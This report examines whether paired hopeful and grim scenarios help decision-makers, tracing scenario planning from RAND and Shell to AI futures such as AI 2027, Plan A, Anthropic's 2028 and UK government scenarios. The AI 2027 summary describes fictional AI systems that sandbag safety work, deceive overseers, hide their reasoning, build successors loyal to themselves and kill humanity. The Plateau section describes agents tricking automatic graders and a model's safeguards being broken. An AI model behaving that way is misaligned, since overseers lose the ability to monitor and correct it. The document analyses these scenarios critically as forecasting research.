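# Do Paired Optimistic and Pessimistic Scenarios Improve Decisions About AI?

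## What is a scenario, and what would count as a better decision?

A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold, offered as possible but not necessarily likely. A scenario pair is two such accounts presented together, one ending well and one badly. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often use such pairs. For example, *AI 2027*, a 2025 narrative by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a single story up to a decision and then splits into two endings. Many of these pairs address decision-makers, mostly legislators and officials. Whether the pairs help them decide better depends partly on what counts as a better decision and partly on the kind of pair.

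### Scenarios, forecasts and deep uncertainty

Suppose a couple are thinking of buying a house in a town where most people work at one factory. A friend tells them there is a 30 per cent chance that the factory will close within ten years. This is a forecast, a statement of what will happen or how probable it is, which anyone can later score against events. A single forecast of 30 per cent proves little either way, but a hundred forecasts give the friend a track record. Another friend describes a scenario, a story in which the owner moves production abroad in year four, the younger families leave, the school loses half its pupils, and the house sells for less than the mortgage. Nobody can score this story in the same way, and the friend need not believe it will happen. It is useful if it helps the couple notice something, perhaps that they could lose their jobs and the value of their house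 in the same month.

Suppose the couple cannot agree on the 30 per cent. One has read about the owner's debts and the other trusts the order book, and neither knows whether a closure would empty the town or draw in commuters from the city. They are in deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term policy from the American research institute RAND, uses the term when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the main forces in a situation interact, what probabilities to give the unknowns, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and arguments about advanced AI usually involve all three.

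Specialists do not share one definition of a scenario, and *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) traces complaints about this back to 1991. This report uses a definition close to the one in the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*. According to that document, scenarios tend to differ from other statements about the future in that they describe many things at once, leave out most of the detail, come in groups, and are presented with less confidence than forecasts. A group usually has between two and seven scenarios, so a pair is the smallest usual size, and the most common advice is to use three or four.

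The same document points out that a scenario must seem likely enough to deserve a busy person's attention, so writing one involves some judgement of probability even when the author declines to state it. The document also calls it a fundamental error to read a scenario as a confident prediction.

### From war games to oil

Scenarios came out of military planning. Prussian officers trained with formal war games in the nineteenth century, and in the 1940s and 1950s analysts, chiefly at the RAND Corporation, adapted these games to international crises in the nuclear age. They wanted to prepare leaders for crises that would move too fast for reflection. A scenario was then a sketch of a difficult but plausible situation to which the players had to respond. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program traces the word to film and theatre, where it meant a brief outline of a plot. The European Environment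 Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) dates scenarios as a formal tool to the late 1950s, when RAND researchers used them to describe states of the world in which rival weapons systems or strategies would have to perform.

Royal Dutch Shell, the oil company, began its own experiment with scenarios in 1971. The best-known account is by Pierre Wack, who ran the planning division. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. They work while the world stays much the same, but fail when a company most needs them. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 per cent the following year, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent. Wack thought planners should accept uncertainty as a permanent feature of business and reason with it, since he did not expect better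 forecasters to solve the problem.

The early attempts were disappointing. Wack's team in France combined two unknowns, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market, into four scenarios. These led to obvious but conflicting strategies, and managers could do nothing with them. It helped to separate what was uncertain from what had already happened but not yet had its effect. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which makes trouble downstream a few days later almost certain. For oil, the team studied each exporting country's reserves and its capacity to spend the revenue, and concluded that the countries with the most oil had little reason to pump it as fast as the West expected.

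In September 1972 Shell's planners showed top management two families of scenarios. In one, a disruption of supply arrived around 1975 and prices rose sharply. In the other, there was enough oil to avoid this. The planners thought the disruption more likely, and built the second family largely to show managers how much they would have to believe in order to go on as before. They nicknamed one of its scenarios "three-miracles" because it needed three extremely unlikely things to happen together. The contrast was therefore not even-handed, even though the planners gave the two families no probabilities. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) records that a General Electric team working at about the same time did attach intuitive probabilities to its four futures for the American consumer market.

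Millett also notes that the word "scenario" changed meaning. Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist who popularized it, used it to mean a hypothetical sequence of events starting from the present. The corporate planners used it to mean alternative end states, however they came about. Paired AI scenarios that share a past and then diverge are closer to Kahn's meaning.

Wack came to think that the purpose of scenarios was to change how decision-makers saw the world, rather than to produce a good document, because managers who kept their old picture of the world would keep behaving as before. According to a 2013 history of the Shell team in Harvard Business Review, the team's scenario planning was never really about prediction.

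### Luck or choice

The couple could write themselves a hopeful and a grim story in two quite different ways.

One version is a circumstance pair, in which the factory either wins a large order and stays open or loses the order and closes. The couple have no say in the outcome, which depends on luck or on facts that nobody in the town yet knows. They have to decide what to do given that either could happen.

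In the other version, the factory closes in year four in both stories. In the hopeful one, the town council buys the site and brings in a technical college. In the grim one, the council argues about the site until the young people have left. The moment when the council acts or fails to act is the branch point, the event or decision at which two scenarios with a common past diverge. Two scenarios separated by a choice are a choice pair, and presenting them amounts to arguing that the choice matters.

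RAND analysts use a technical version of this distinction, separating "exogenous uncertainties", which decision-makers can't control, from "policy levers", the actions they can take. Each scenario in their computer runs combines one guess about how the world works with one strategy. A circumstance pair changes the guess, and a choice pair changes the strategy. If an author changes both at once, the reader can't tell which change produced the ending.

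Shell's families of 1972 were circumstances for Shell, because it had no control over what the Gulf states would do with their oil. An early and influential choice pair came from Anglo American, the largest mining company in South Africa, which drew up two futures for the country in 1980. On the "High Road" the opposing sides negotiated a settlement, and on the "Low Road" they fought until the country fell into civil war. The company published both in 1986, and presenters took them to hundreds of audiences, including F. W. de Klerk and his cabinet. Adam Kahane, who once led a scenario team at Shell, writes in *Transformative Scenario Planning* (Ethik und Militär, 2018) that the two roads helped white South Africans accept the need for change and partly influenced de Klerk's decision in 1990 to release Nelson Mandela and open talks. He may be right, but he runs such exercises himself, and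 de Klerk was under many other pressures.

Kahane separates planning that adapts to the future from planning that tries to influence it. In a neighbourhood with a lot of crime, one can fit better locks or work with others to reduce the crime. The two kinds of pair are not equally useful for these two purposes. When the futures are outside one's control, it is worth looking for a robust action, meaning one that does acceptably well in every future considered even if it is best in none. A robust action is unnecessary when one's own decision determines which future happens, so if the council believes the choice pair, it should buy the site.

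But the couple do not sit on the council, so for them its choice is a circumstance to insure against. Likewise, if two AI scenarios differ in whether the American government restrains its AI companies, they are a choice pair for the president and a circumstance pair for a Canadian minister.

### Why the two stories share their milestones

Some AI pairs also share capability milestones. A capability milestone is a stated level of AI ability, such as automating AI research, that a scenario's AI systems reach at a stated time. If AI improved gradually over thirty years in a hopeful story but overtook human researchers in three years in a grim one, a reader could not tell whether wise government or the extra twenty-seven years made the difference. When both stories have the same systems on the same dates, only the response to them can explain the different endings, just as an experimenter isolates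 one variable by holding the others constant. The factory closing in year four serves the same purpose in the council's two stories.

Paired scenarios are only partly like an experiment, because the author decides the results. Shared milestones make the author's claim about cause and effect clear enough to argue with, but they are not evidence that it is true. A serious response may also change the timing of the milestones, since a government that slows AI development delays the later ones. Two such scenarios can share dates only up to the branch point. After that, they may reach the same abilities at different times, and the delay is part of what the response achieved.

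### Three tests of improvement

A pair can change a decision without improving it. There are three places to look for an improvement.

- **Beliefs.** Does the reader end up with a more accurate view of the world? Part of this is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur.
- **Choice.** Does the reader pick a better option from those available, given what anyone could have known at the time? One measure is regret, the gap between what an action yields in a given future and what the best action for that future would have yielded. Shell's planners used it in 1973, when they worked out how much the company would regret preparing for an oil shock that then failed to arrive for five or fifteen years.
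- **Results.** Do things go better in the world?

These do not always go together. The couple might judge the factory's prospects correctly and buy anyway because they like the garden. Or they might buy recklessly and do well because the factory thrives.

Few studies measure whether using scenarios improves results. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies that evaluated scenarios in some way, and found only one that concretely assessed the effect on an organisation's performance. In that study, of British water suppliers and IT consultancies, scenario use went along with higher profits and returns on capital. But Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, observe that its design cannot rule out that stronger firms are more likely to take up scenario planning. They explain that better studies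 are scarce because firms seldom publicise how they make strategy, practitioners work in different ways, and so many outside factors affect a thirty-year investment that no one can credit its outcome to the method. Phadnis and colleagues tested experts' judgement instead, and most other experimenters have done something similar.

The record is mixed even for Shell, which people usually cite as the success story because it supposedly saw the 1973 oil crisis coming. By Wack's own account, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios in the months after they were presented. The planners tried again with a sharper set in 1973, and the embargo that October persuaded the remaining doubters. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026) goes further, saying that Shell ignored its first scenarios because a small group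 of planners in London had written them without involving enough senior people. Even if every manager had acted at once, we could not compare the results with how Shell would have done without scenarios.

A more recent case has the same weakness. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, summarise an insider's study of NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2006 the centre's leadership rejected scenarios that gave a large role to commercial spaceflight, which many of them thought unrealistic. The centre later formed partnerships with industry, and the insider partly credits the scenarios. But commercial spaceflight had meanwhile become real, which might have led the centre to form those partnerships without any scenarios. Chermack and colleagues refer to the method's "proven advantages" and also report that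 the field has no standard objective criteria for judging a scenario's quality.

The results test is even harder to apply to AI scenarios. Shell's planners wrote for a known client who could act on their work, whereas a published AI pair goes to many governments and companies at once. The European Environment Agency found that public bodies often struggle even to agree on who the client is. And if a pair persuades a government to avert the pessimistic outcome, there is no later outcome to confirm that the warning was right. Researchers have therefore mostly measured beliefs and choices.

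### Hopes and worries

The main hope is that sets of scenarios will get people to consider futures they tend to dismiss because they are unexpected or uncomfortable. RAND credits sets with doing this by putting a familiar story next to an unwelcome one. People who favour different futures may then concede that more than one is plausible. A set can also include signposts, which are observable events named in advance that show which scenario the world is approaching. An organisation that has thought through its response can then move sooner. Writers of choice pairs also hope that readers who see the same technology end well and badly will take the response seriously, whereas a grim story alone might lead to resignation and a hopeful one to complacency.

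RAND warns that any small number of stories about the long-term future is bound to be wrong. A reader given two may still think they are the only possibilities, or that they are equally likely. Treating them as equally likely can be a form of false balance, which means giving two positions equal space or standing when the evidence for them is unequal. Vivid detail may also make a story seem more probable than it is. Some practitioners fear that scenarios will change nothing. At an anniversary gathering described in strategy+business, the complaint was that scenario work had dwindled into a three- or four-day workshop, after which everyone returned to business as usual. Planners may also use scenarios to justify what they have already decided to do. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program gives the example of the Japanese war games for the Battle of Midway, where a strong wish for a particular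 result made it look easy.

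## Which AI scenarios come in contrasting pairs, and what do the two halves share?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), the best-known pair of AI scenarios, tells one story up to October 2027 and then gives it two endings. In one, AI wipes out the human race in 2030, and in the other, people keep control of AI and begin to settle the solar system. Some other pairs are built around a policy and some around technical luck, and this difference affects what a reader can learn from them.

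### One past, two votes

The story follows two fictional rivals, the American company OpenBrain and the Chinese company DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI systems that speed up AI research, so each system helps to build the next. In early 2026, Agent-1 makes the company's progress on algorithms 50 per cent faster than it would be without AI. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and a month later Chinese spies steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Agent-3 arrives in March. It programs better than the best human engineers and is cheap enough for OpenBrain to run 200,000 copies. By June the company is making about a year's progress on algorithms every month. By September it has Agent-4, a single copy of which does AI research better than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times the speed of human thought.

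From Agent-3 onwards, the systems do much of their reasoning in long lists of numbers instead of English, so researchers can no longer read it. Training has also left Agent-4 misaligned, with goals its makers didn't intend. The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. When testers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been holding back on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also keep picking up signs of deception and takeover. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, but DeepCent is only two months behind. In October somebody leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, the public is furious, and the government sets up a committee to oversee OpenBrain jointly with the company's leaders.

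The two endings split at that committee's vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the "race" ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the "slowdown" ending, so two members switching sides would change the ending.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company. In December 2027 the company reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice and give it more and more autonomy. In 2029 America and China end their arms race by replacing both countries' AI systems with a single one, Consensus-1. It serves the two AI systems that designed it rather than either government, and in mid-2030 it releases biological weapons.

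After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies and gather enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The next system, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it makes AI research only 20 times faster, while Agent-4 could make it 70 times faster. OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent shrinks. To protect it, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to move most of the computing power of five American competitors to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. By January 2028 the researchers have a system with the goals they intended, and by April they have a superintelligent one. This ending also includes a treaty with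 China and a Consensus-1, but this time the American AI tells the White House what the two systems have really agreed.

Even after they diverge, the two endings share the arms build-up, the robot factories, the treaty and nearly the same date for superintelligence, which the vote to slow down delays by only four months. The pair comes about as close as any published one to holding capability constant and changing only the response.

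But the vote doesn't explain the whole difference between the endings. For the slowdown to end well, safety research must succeed in about three months, the president must take computing power away from five companies, and the people in charge of the AI must not use it to seize power. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They describe the ending as muddling through with "luck, rude awakenings, pivots" and hard technical work, and they call its assumptions about alignment optimistic. A committee could vote to slow down, fail to fix the AI and lose control anyway. The scenario has no third ending in which this happens, so readers may overestimate how much the vote matters.

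It is also debatable whether the hopeful ending is hopeful. By 2028 the committee, now ten to twenty technology executives and government officials, controls superintelligent AI. *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee ever gives up this power. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the group's later work, describe the scenario's endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by one of the co-authors, sums up the outcomes as "oligarchy or extinction". On that reading, both endings are catastrophes, though one is less severe.

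### The grim ending came first

Kokotajlo and colleagues started their story in the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, several times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than a hundred readers. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending, and the one they reached was the race. Afterwards they wrote a more hopeful branch "starting from roughly the same premises", which also went through several versions.

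Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending by asking what would happen next. For the slowdown ending, they asked what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point, so they fixed the outcome in advance and looked only for the best route to it. The website gives the endings equal standing by letting readers choose between them, but the team found the race more plausible and attached no odds to either. Shell's 1972 scenarios were also uneven, but its planners wrote the comfortable one to discredit it, while Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped the slowdown ending would start a conversation about better outcomes.

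The authors call the whole work a forecast and say their goal is accuracy. That is a fair description of the dates, which anyone can check against events. For the race ending, they list four capability milestones in 2027: an AI that outdoes the best human programmers in March, one that outdoes human researchers at every part of AI research in August, one vastly better than the best AI researcher in November, and superintelligence in December. They chose 2027 as the single most likely year but thought the real date could well be later, and that progress during that year could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than in the story. The endings are much harder to score, because at most one can happen, and neither will be tested if the committee's vote never takes place.

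AI 2027 states firmly that neither of its endings is a recommendation. It supports the committee's decision to slow down in the hopeful ending, but it does not endorse many of the other choices in that branch.

### Plan A, a hopeful future written as advice

The AI Futures Project published its advice in July 2026 in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

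*Introducing Plan A*, whose author also wrote some of the scenario, explains that the story starts on a timeline like that of *AI 2027*, but from then on America makes only good choices. Everyone else behaves as the authors think they really would, which includes trying to cheat America when that would benefit them. China still agrees to a deal, partly because it too fears losing control of events and partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

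The deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the heavy power consumption of large data centres. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5 per cent of them. All of these chips go into licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. The authors calculate that a country secretly training AI on the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

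That calculation sets one deadline, and there are others because treaties break down and better chips and algorithms will eventually let someone train dangerous AI on equipment too small to find. So the two governments cap AI capability and raise the cap together, rather than halting development. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as able as the most brilliant humans, keep these in guarded data centres, and put them to work on alignment. Around 2040, when they are sure alignment is solved, they allow superintelligence. Thomas Larsen, one of the group's members, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the change over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

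The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is also hopeful, but it is a forecast, while Plan A is a recommendation. Its American leaders are as vain and short-sighted as its authors expect real ones to be. Some daydream about taking over the world, and when their AI system offers the president a compromise with China, he decides to try to beat China outright. Plan A drops this realism about leaders, but only for America. The objection that no president would do this is a good one against a forecast, but it is beside the point for a recommendation unless the plan is so unlikely that working towards it would waste effort better spent elsewhere. More serious objections to Plan A are that it would fail even if America followed it, or that another plan would be better.

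*Plan A* gives its own scenario a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, according to a summary by the Japanese company TIMEWELL. It also sketches four alternatives. In Plan B America sabotages China's AI work, in Plan C it spends some of its lead on safety, in Plan D it races at full speed, and in Plan S it halts development indefinitely. Plan D is rated the likeliest, at 25 to 50 per cent. The two endings of *AI 2027* roughly match Plan D and Plan C. Within fifteen months, the same group had gone from two futures without odds to five plans with odds on at least some of them.

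Readers may still treat the race ending and Plan A as a pair, since one group wrote both and the starting points are similar. They would then be comparing what the group expects of real politicians with what it would like from ideal ones. That comparison shows how much good choices could be worth, if the group is right about the technology. It cannot show the value of a partly successful attempt at Plan A, which a government is more likely to manage than a perfect one.

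### When the branch point is a technical result

*The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five scenarios with two endings each. The centre sorted them mainly by whether AI research done by AI leads to rapid progress or progress levels off, and by whether one developer dominates the field or many compete. Each scenario lists its assumptions, so a reader can reject one without rejecting the rest.

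The Centre for Future Generations drew on its own staff, a panel of outside experts, and informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. Agreement between its scenarios and *AI 2027* is therefore not fully independent evidence.

In the "Plateau" scenario, for example, both halves share the same events until the middle of 2027. Developers use up the good text on the internet, and adding computing power helps less and less. They try to train AI agents with automatic graders, but the agents learn to trick the graders instead of mastering the tasks. Investors lose patience, America slides towards a recession, and Europe catches up with small, cheap models that run on a phone. At the start of 2027, the leading company, called FrontierAI, makes one last bet on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model.

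In the ending "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains. AI shares collapse and start-ups close, but the useful products survive and people have time to adapt. Cybercrime rises, though large companies and essential services have good defences by then, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary tool.

In "Decentralised mayhem" the run succeeds. Four months later a second company, OmniAI, matches the result and releases its model's weights for anyone to download, with safeguards against misuse. Governments decline to intervene because public services have come to rely on free models. In December 2027 a group of researchers breaks the safeguards, and uncensored copies spread. Ransomware hits shops, delivery networks and town councils, and people lose trust in the news. America, the EU and China then rush through bans on publishing large models, but these come too late for this one because nobody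 can recall a model that is already on the internet.

FrontierAI makes the same bet in both endings, and they split on whether it works, which nobody chooses. For a government, this is therefore a circumstance pair. It also differs from *AI 2027* in that the halves do not share capability milestones after the split, because AI is much stronger in the grim ending. The damage in "Decentralised mayhem" comes from decisions as well as from the breakthrough. OmniAI releases the weights, officials overlook what the breakthrough means, and most organisations ignore a warning to improve their security. A reader who misses this could conclude that things go well when AI disappoints. A third ending in which the run succeeded and officials took the warning seriously would have let readers tell how much harm came from the technology and how much from the response.

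The centre's pairs do not all set a good ending against a bad one. Both endings of its "Big AI" scenario, in which a few companies dominate, carry a warning. In one, tireless digital workers bring growth at the expense of labour and ethics. In the other, firms become so powerful that governments cannot challenge them. The centre gives no odds for the endings in the Plateau pair, but it says in its summary that AI futures without disruption are unlikely.

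Events have already overtaken "Plateau", which had progress levelling off by late 2026, with general-purpose agents that lose track of long tasks. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, cites measurements by the evaluator METR showing the opposite. In March 2024, leading models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human around 4 minutes. By February 2026, they did so on tasks that take 12 hours. If the common past of a pair of scenarios turns out wrong, both endings lose their starting point, however carefully the author balanced them. The centre reduced this risk by writing five separate pasts, whereas *AI 2027* has only one.

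### Two sizes of American lead

Anthropic's *2028* is the most openly political of these works. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in May 2026 to argue for keeping America and its allies ahead of China in AI. It describes two versions of the world in 2028, each in a few paragraphs about who leads, who sells to whom, and who can hack whom, without a month-by-month story.

In the optimistic scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028, and the gap is growing. Democracies set the rules for AI, and most of the world buys American systems. In the pessimistic scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts AI to use faster across its economy and armed forces, its hackers have got further into critical systems abroad, and its cheap data centres are spreading through poorer countries.

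Both versions assume that transformative AI has arrived by 2028 and that China still cannot make enough advanced chips of its own. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company NVIDIA in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. China can therefore keep up only by getting American chips or copying American models. It gets the chips through smugglers and by renting data centres abroad. To copy the models, Chinese companies open thousands of fake accounts, collect a model's answers and train their own systems on them, which Anthropic calls a distillation attack. The two versions differ in whether American policymakers close off these routes. Anthropic recommends that policymakers close them and promote exports of American AI.

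This makes it a choice pair, with the policy built into the hopeful half. Anthropic's introduction describes a grim future in which Chinese companies catch up and even overtake America, but in the scenario itself they remain a few months behind. Anthropic puts America's present lead at "at least several months", so the detailed scenario roughly keeps today's gap while AI systems become much more powerful. Whether that would be a disaster depends on whether small gaps matter more as AI improves, which Anthropic argues mainly outside the two scenarios. It gives no odds for either scenario. It also has a commercial interest, since measures against copying and in favour of American exports would help its business. That is no reason to dismiss the argument, but Anthropic had already decided the policy was right and did not write the scenarios to help readers judge it.

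*AI 2027* describes a danger that Anthropic's two scenarios leave out. In its race ending, America stays ahead of China until the two countries replace their AI systems with a joint one, which then kills almost everyone. Nobody loses control of an AI system in either of Anthropic's scenarios. Anthropic does worry about safety, and argues that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing, but it treats this as a consequence of a narrow lead and not as a danger that could also lead to disaster with a wide one. America leads by about three months in the race ending, so the catastrophe there also supports Anthropic's fear of a close race.

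The hopeful halves also suggest different policies towards China. Anthropic's depends on America staying well ahead, while Plan A depends on a deal. The two policies are partly compatible. In Plan A, China signs partly because it is behind America, and Anthropic says it supports talks on safety and expects them to go best when America has a large lead. But someone who read only one of these works would find only one answer to what a good future requires, and would have no reason to suspect there was another.

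### Futures without a grim twin

The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit, has also contrasted two AI futures, but both are hopeful. One is about "Tool AI", systems that remain under human direction, and the other is about "d/acc", the programmer Vitalik Buterin's term for speeding up defensive and decentralised technologies. Comparing them can help a reader consider which good outcome to aim for, but because neither ends badly, they are less useful for working out what to guard against.

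The main alternative to pairing is the British set of June 2026. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, began with the things it did not know. It lists six critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter a great deal and could go either way:

- how capable AI becomes
- how widely companies and countries share in developing and using it
- how secure and controllable it is
- how far people adopt it
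- how many jobs it displaces
- how much countries cooperate

The method dates from an earlier set of scenarios that the office built in 2023 with more than 70 experts. That set used five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and threw out the combinations that made no sense. Thirteen remained, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For 2026 the office separated job losses from adoption, because AI could spread widely without putting many people out of work, and revised its account of the evidence. Six uncertainties give 64 combinations of extremes, and the office now uses a five-point scale for each, so any short list of scenarios leaves out nearly everything that could happen. A pair of scenarios does too, but this method lets the reader see how much is missing.

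The five scenarios fall into three groups by how capable AI is by 2030. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. Few organisations adopt AI in "Slow Burn", and security measures contain most of the harm. In "Open Frontier", adoption is much wider, job losses are considerable, and security measures struggle to contain the harm. If progress continues at its present rate, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In "Augmented Growth", the economy then booms and humans are still involved in most work. In "Transformation Economy", AI displaces humans from most tasks and the profits go largely overseas.

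The unpaired design therefore contains two pairs, each of which holds the level of AI ability roughly constant, much as *AI 2027* does. The fastest group, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually everything, contains only "Take-Off", where the economy grows substantially but misaligned systems pose severe risks and countries racing one another neglect safety. Officials will find no story in which such rapid progress turns out well. *AI 2027* has two versions of take-off but nothing slower, so reading both would give someone a better spread of futures than either provides alone.

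The office's five scenarios differ most from the choice pairs in leaving the response to the reader. The office deliberately assumed that the British government does nothing new in any of them, so that officials can test their own policies against each one. It adds that better futures are possible with the right intervention. Anthropic and the AI Futures Project wrote the response into the story, so their readers see the results the author imagined. Users of the British method have to imagine the results themselves, which is more work, but they aren't told in advance which policy will succeed. The office declined to estimate how likely each scenario is, and it says the real future will probably mix elements of several.

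The five works that include a bad outcome compare as follows.

| Work | Author | What the futures share | What separates them | Probabilities | Policy recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Events up to October 2027, and superintelligence within four months of each other | A committee's vote, then the success or failure of safety work | None for the endings | No, though the authors prefer the vote to slow down |
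| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project | A starting point like that of *AI 2027* | The response, from a US–China deal to a full-speed race | Plan A 3–15%, Plan D 25–50% | Yes, a verified slowdown with China |
| *The future of AI*, "Plateau" pair | Centre for Future Generations | Slowing progress up to mid-2027 | The result of one large training run | None for the endings | General advice to build resilience |
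| *2028* | Anthropic | Transformative AI by 2028 and weak Chinese chipmaking | An American lead of 12–24 months or of only a few | None | Yes, tighter chip controls, action against copying, and AI exports |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Government Office for Science | The level of AI ability, within each of two groups | Adoption, security, job losses and other uncertainties | None, by design | No, and no new British policy in any scenario |

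## Do people choose more robust options after working with several scenarios?

In the most direct experiment on this question, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017), people who planned with scenarios chose robust strategies more often than people who planned with forecasts. A 2009 European Environment Agency review, which Lempert also worked on, had found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims made for scenarios. Since then, other teams have tested transport experts and students, and most of their results also favour scenarios. However, nearly all of these studies measured what people chose or believed on the day, and the robust choice is not always the better one.

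### A fishery with 79 possible policies

Gong's participants managed an imaginary fishery and had to balance economic and environmental goals. Columbia Climate School's project description, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, explains that scientists in the exercise disagreed about basic facts, such as how large a catch the stock could sustain, so participants couldn't be certain what would happen to the fish.

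Participants used a computer dashboard to build policies and explore how they would perform in a wide range of futures. Andrew Parker, another member of the team, gave the details in a talk reported in Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023). Of the 79 possible combinations of measures, 18 had a relatively high expected value, which is the average of a policy's results across the possible futures, weighted by how likely each future is. Five of those 18 were also robust, meaning they did well across a wide range of futures.

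The researchers randomly gave each participant either a forecast display, which included probabilities, or a scenario display, which showed alternative futures without them. Both groups explored the policies in much the same way and were equally good at finding one with a high expected value. But the scenario group chose one of the five robust policies significantly more often. Gong and colleagues attributed this largely to the scenario group paying more attention to the worst futures. People in the forecast group were more likely to agree that they had pictured a single future and planned for it. The probabilities did not seem to help them.

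Because assignment was random, we can be fairly confident that the display caused the difference. The difference is also statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, but it can still be small.

When the project began in 2011, the researchers hypothesized that scenarios would help people redesign their options. They planned to leave the best strategy off the initial menu and measure how often participants found it. But in the published experiment, the two groups searched similarly and differed only in their final choices. Advocates of AI scenarios often hope that readers will think of policies they would otherwise have missed. This experiment gives more support to the narrower hope that scenarios will make people more likely to pick a good policy they already have in front of them.

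### Three workshops on freight

Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops at American transport agencies that wanted advice on real investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The organisers handpicked the experts who took part, including owners of haulage firms, transport executives from large companies and government planners.

A few days before each workshop, the experts filled in an online questionnaire about the investments. For the first two workshops, they answered whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers assigned the experts at random to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. In the morning, each group watched a video about its scenario, discussed what the region would need in that world, and voted with poker chips. Each expert had 100 points to divide among the investments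 and had to veto one to three as wasteful. The experts then filled in the questionnaire again. After lunch, the groups presented their votes to one another and looked for investments that were useful in all or most of the scenarios and wasteful in none. Finally, the experts filled in the questionnaire a third time.

People often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence. In earlier experiments with students, Schoemaker found that scenarios lowered confidence, while Kuhn and Sniezek found that they raised it. Phadnis and colleagues found no overall change. At their second workshop, held at a port, average confidence in 15 possible investments was 0.811 before the scenarios and 0.814 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is certainty. The average barely moved because the rises and falls in confidence cancelled out, although 69.5 per cent of the 285 individual judgements changed.

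That 69.5 per cent includes small changes. An expert's judgement could count as changed if it went from yes to no, or if it moved just one step on a seven-step confidence scale. Anyone who answers such a question twice within a week may move a step without having learned anything. At the first workshop, where the scale had only four steps, 55.1 per cent of judgements changed.

When experts changed a judgement after the morning session at the port, they tended to move towards their group's vote. Overall, 47.2 per cent of the changes were favourable to the investment and 52.8 per cent were unfavourable. The favourable share was 62.9 per cent for investments that the expert's group had voted useful in its scenario, and the unfavourable share was 68.6 per cent for those it had voted wasteful.

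This is only partly good news. In the questionnaire, the experts were advising on the next 30 years, whatever happened. Scenarios were assigned by lot, so working with one gave an expert no evidence that it would come true. Some experts may have noticed an overlooked use for a rail line, which is a good reason to change one's mind. Others may have begun planning for the scenario they had spent the morning on. The results don't separate these two explanations, and someone who reads only one scenario of an AI pair could change their mind for either reason.

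After the morning session at the port, experts changed only 36.5 per cent of the judgements they had held with complete certainty, compared with 71.3 per cent of judgements overall. Part of this gap comes from the scale, because someone who is already certain cannot become more certain.

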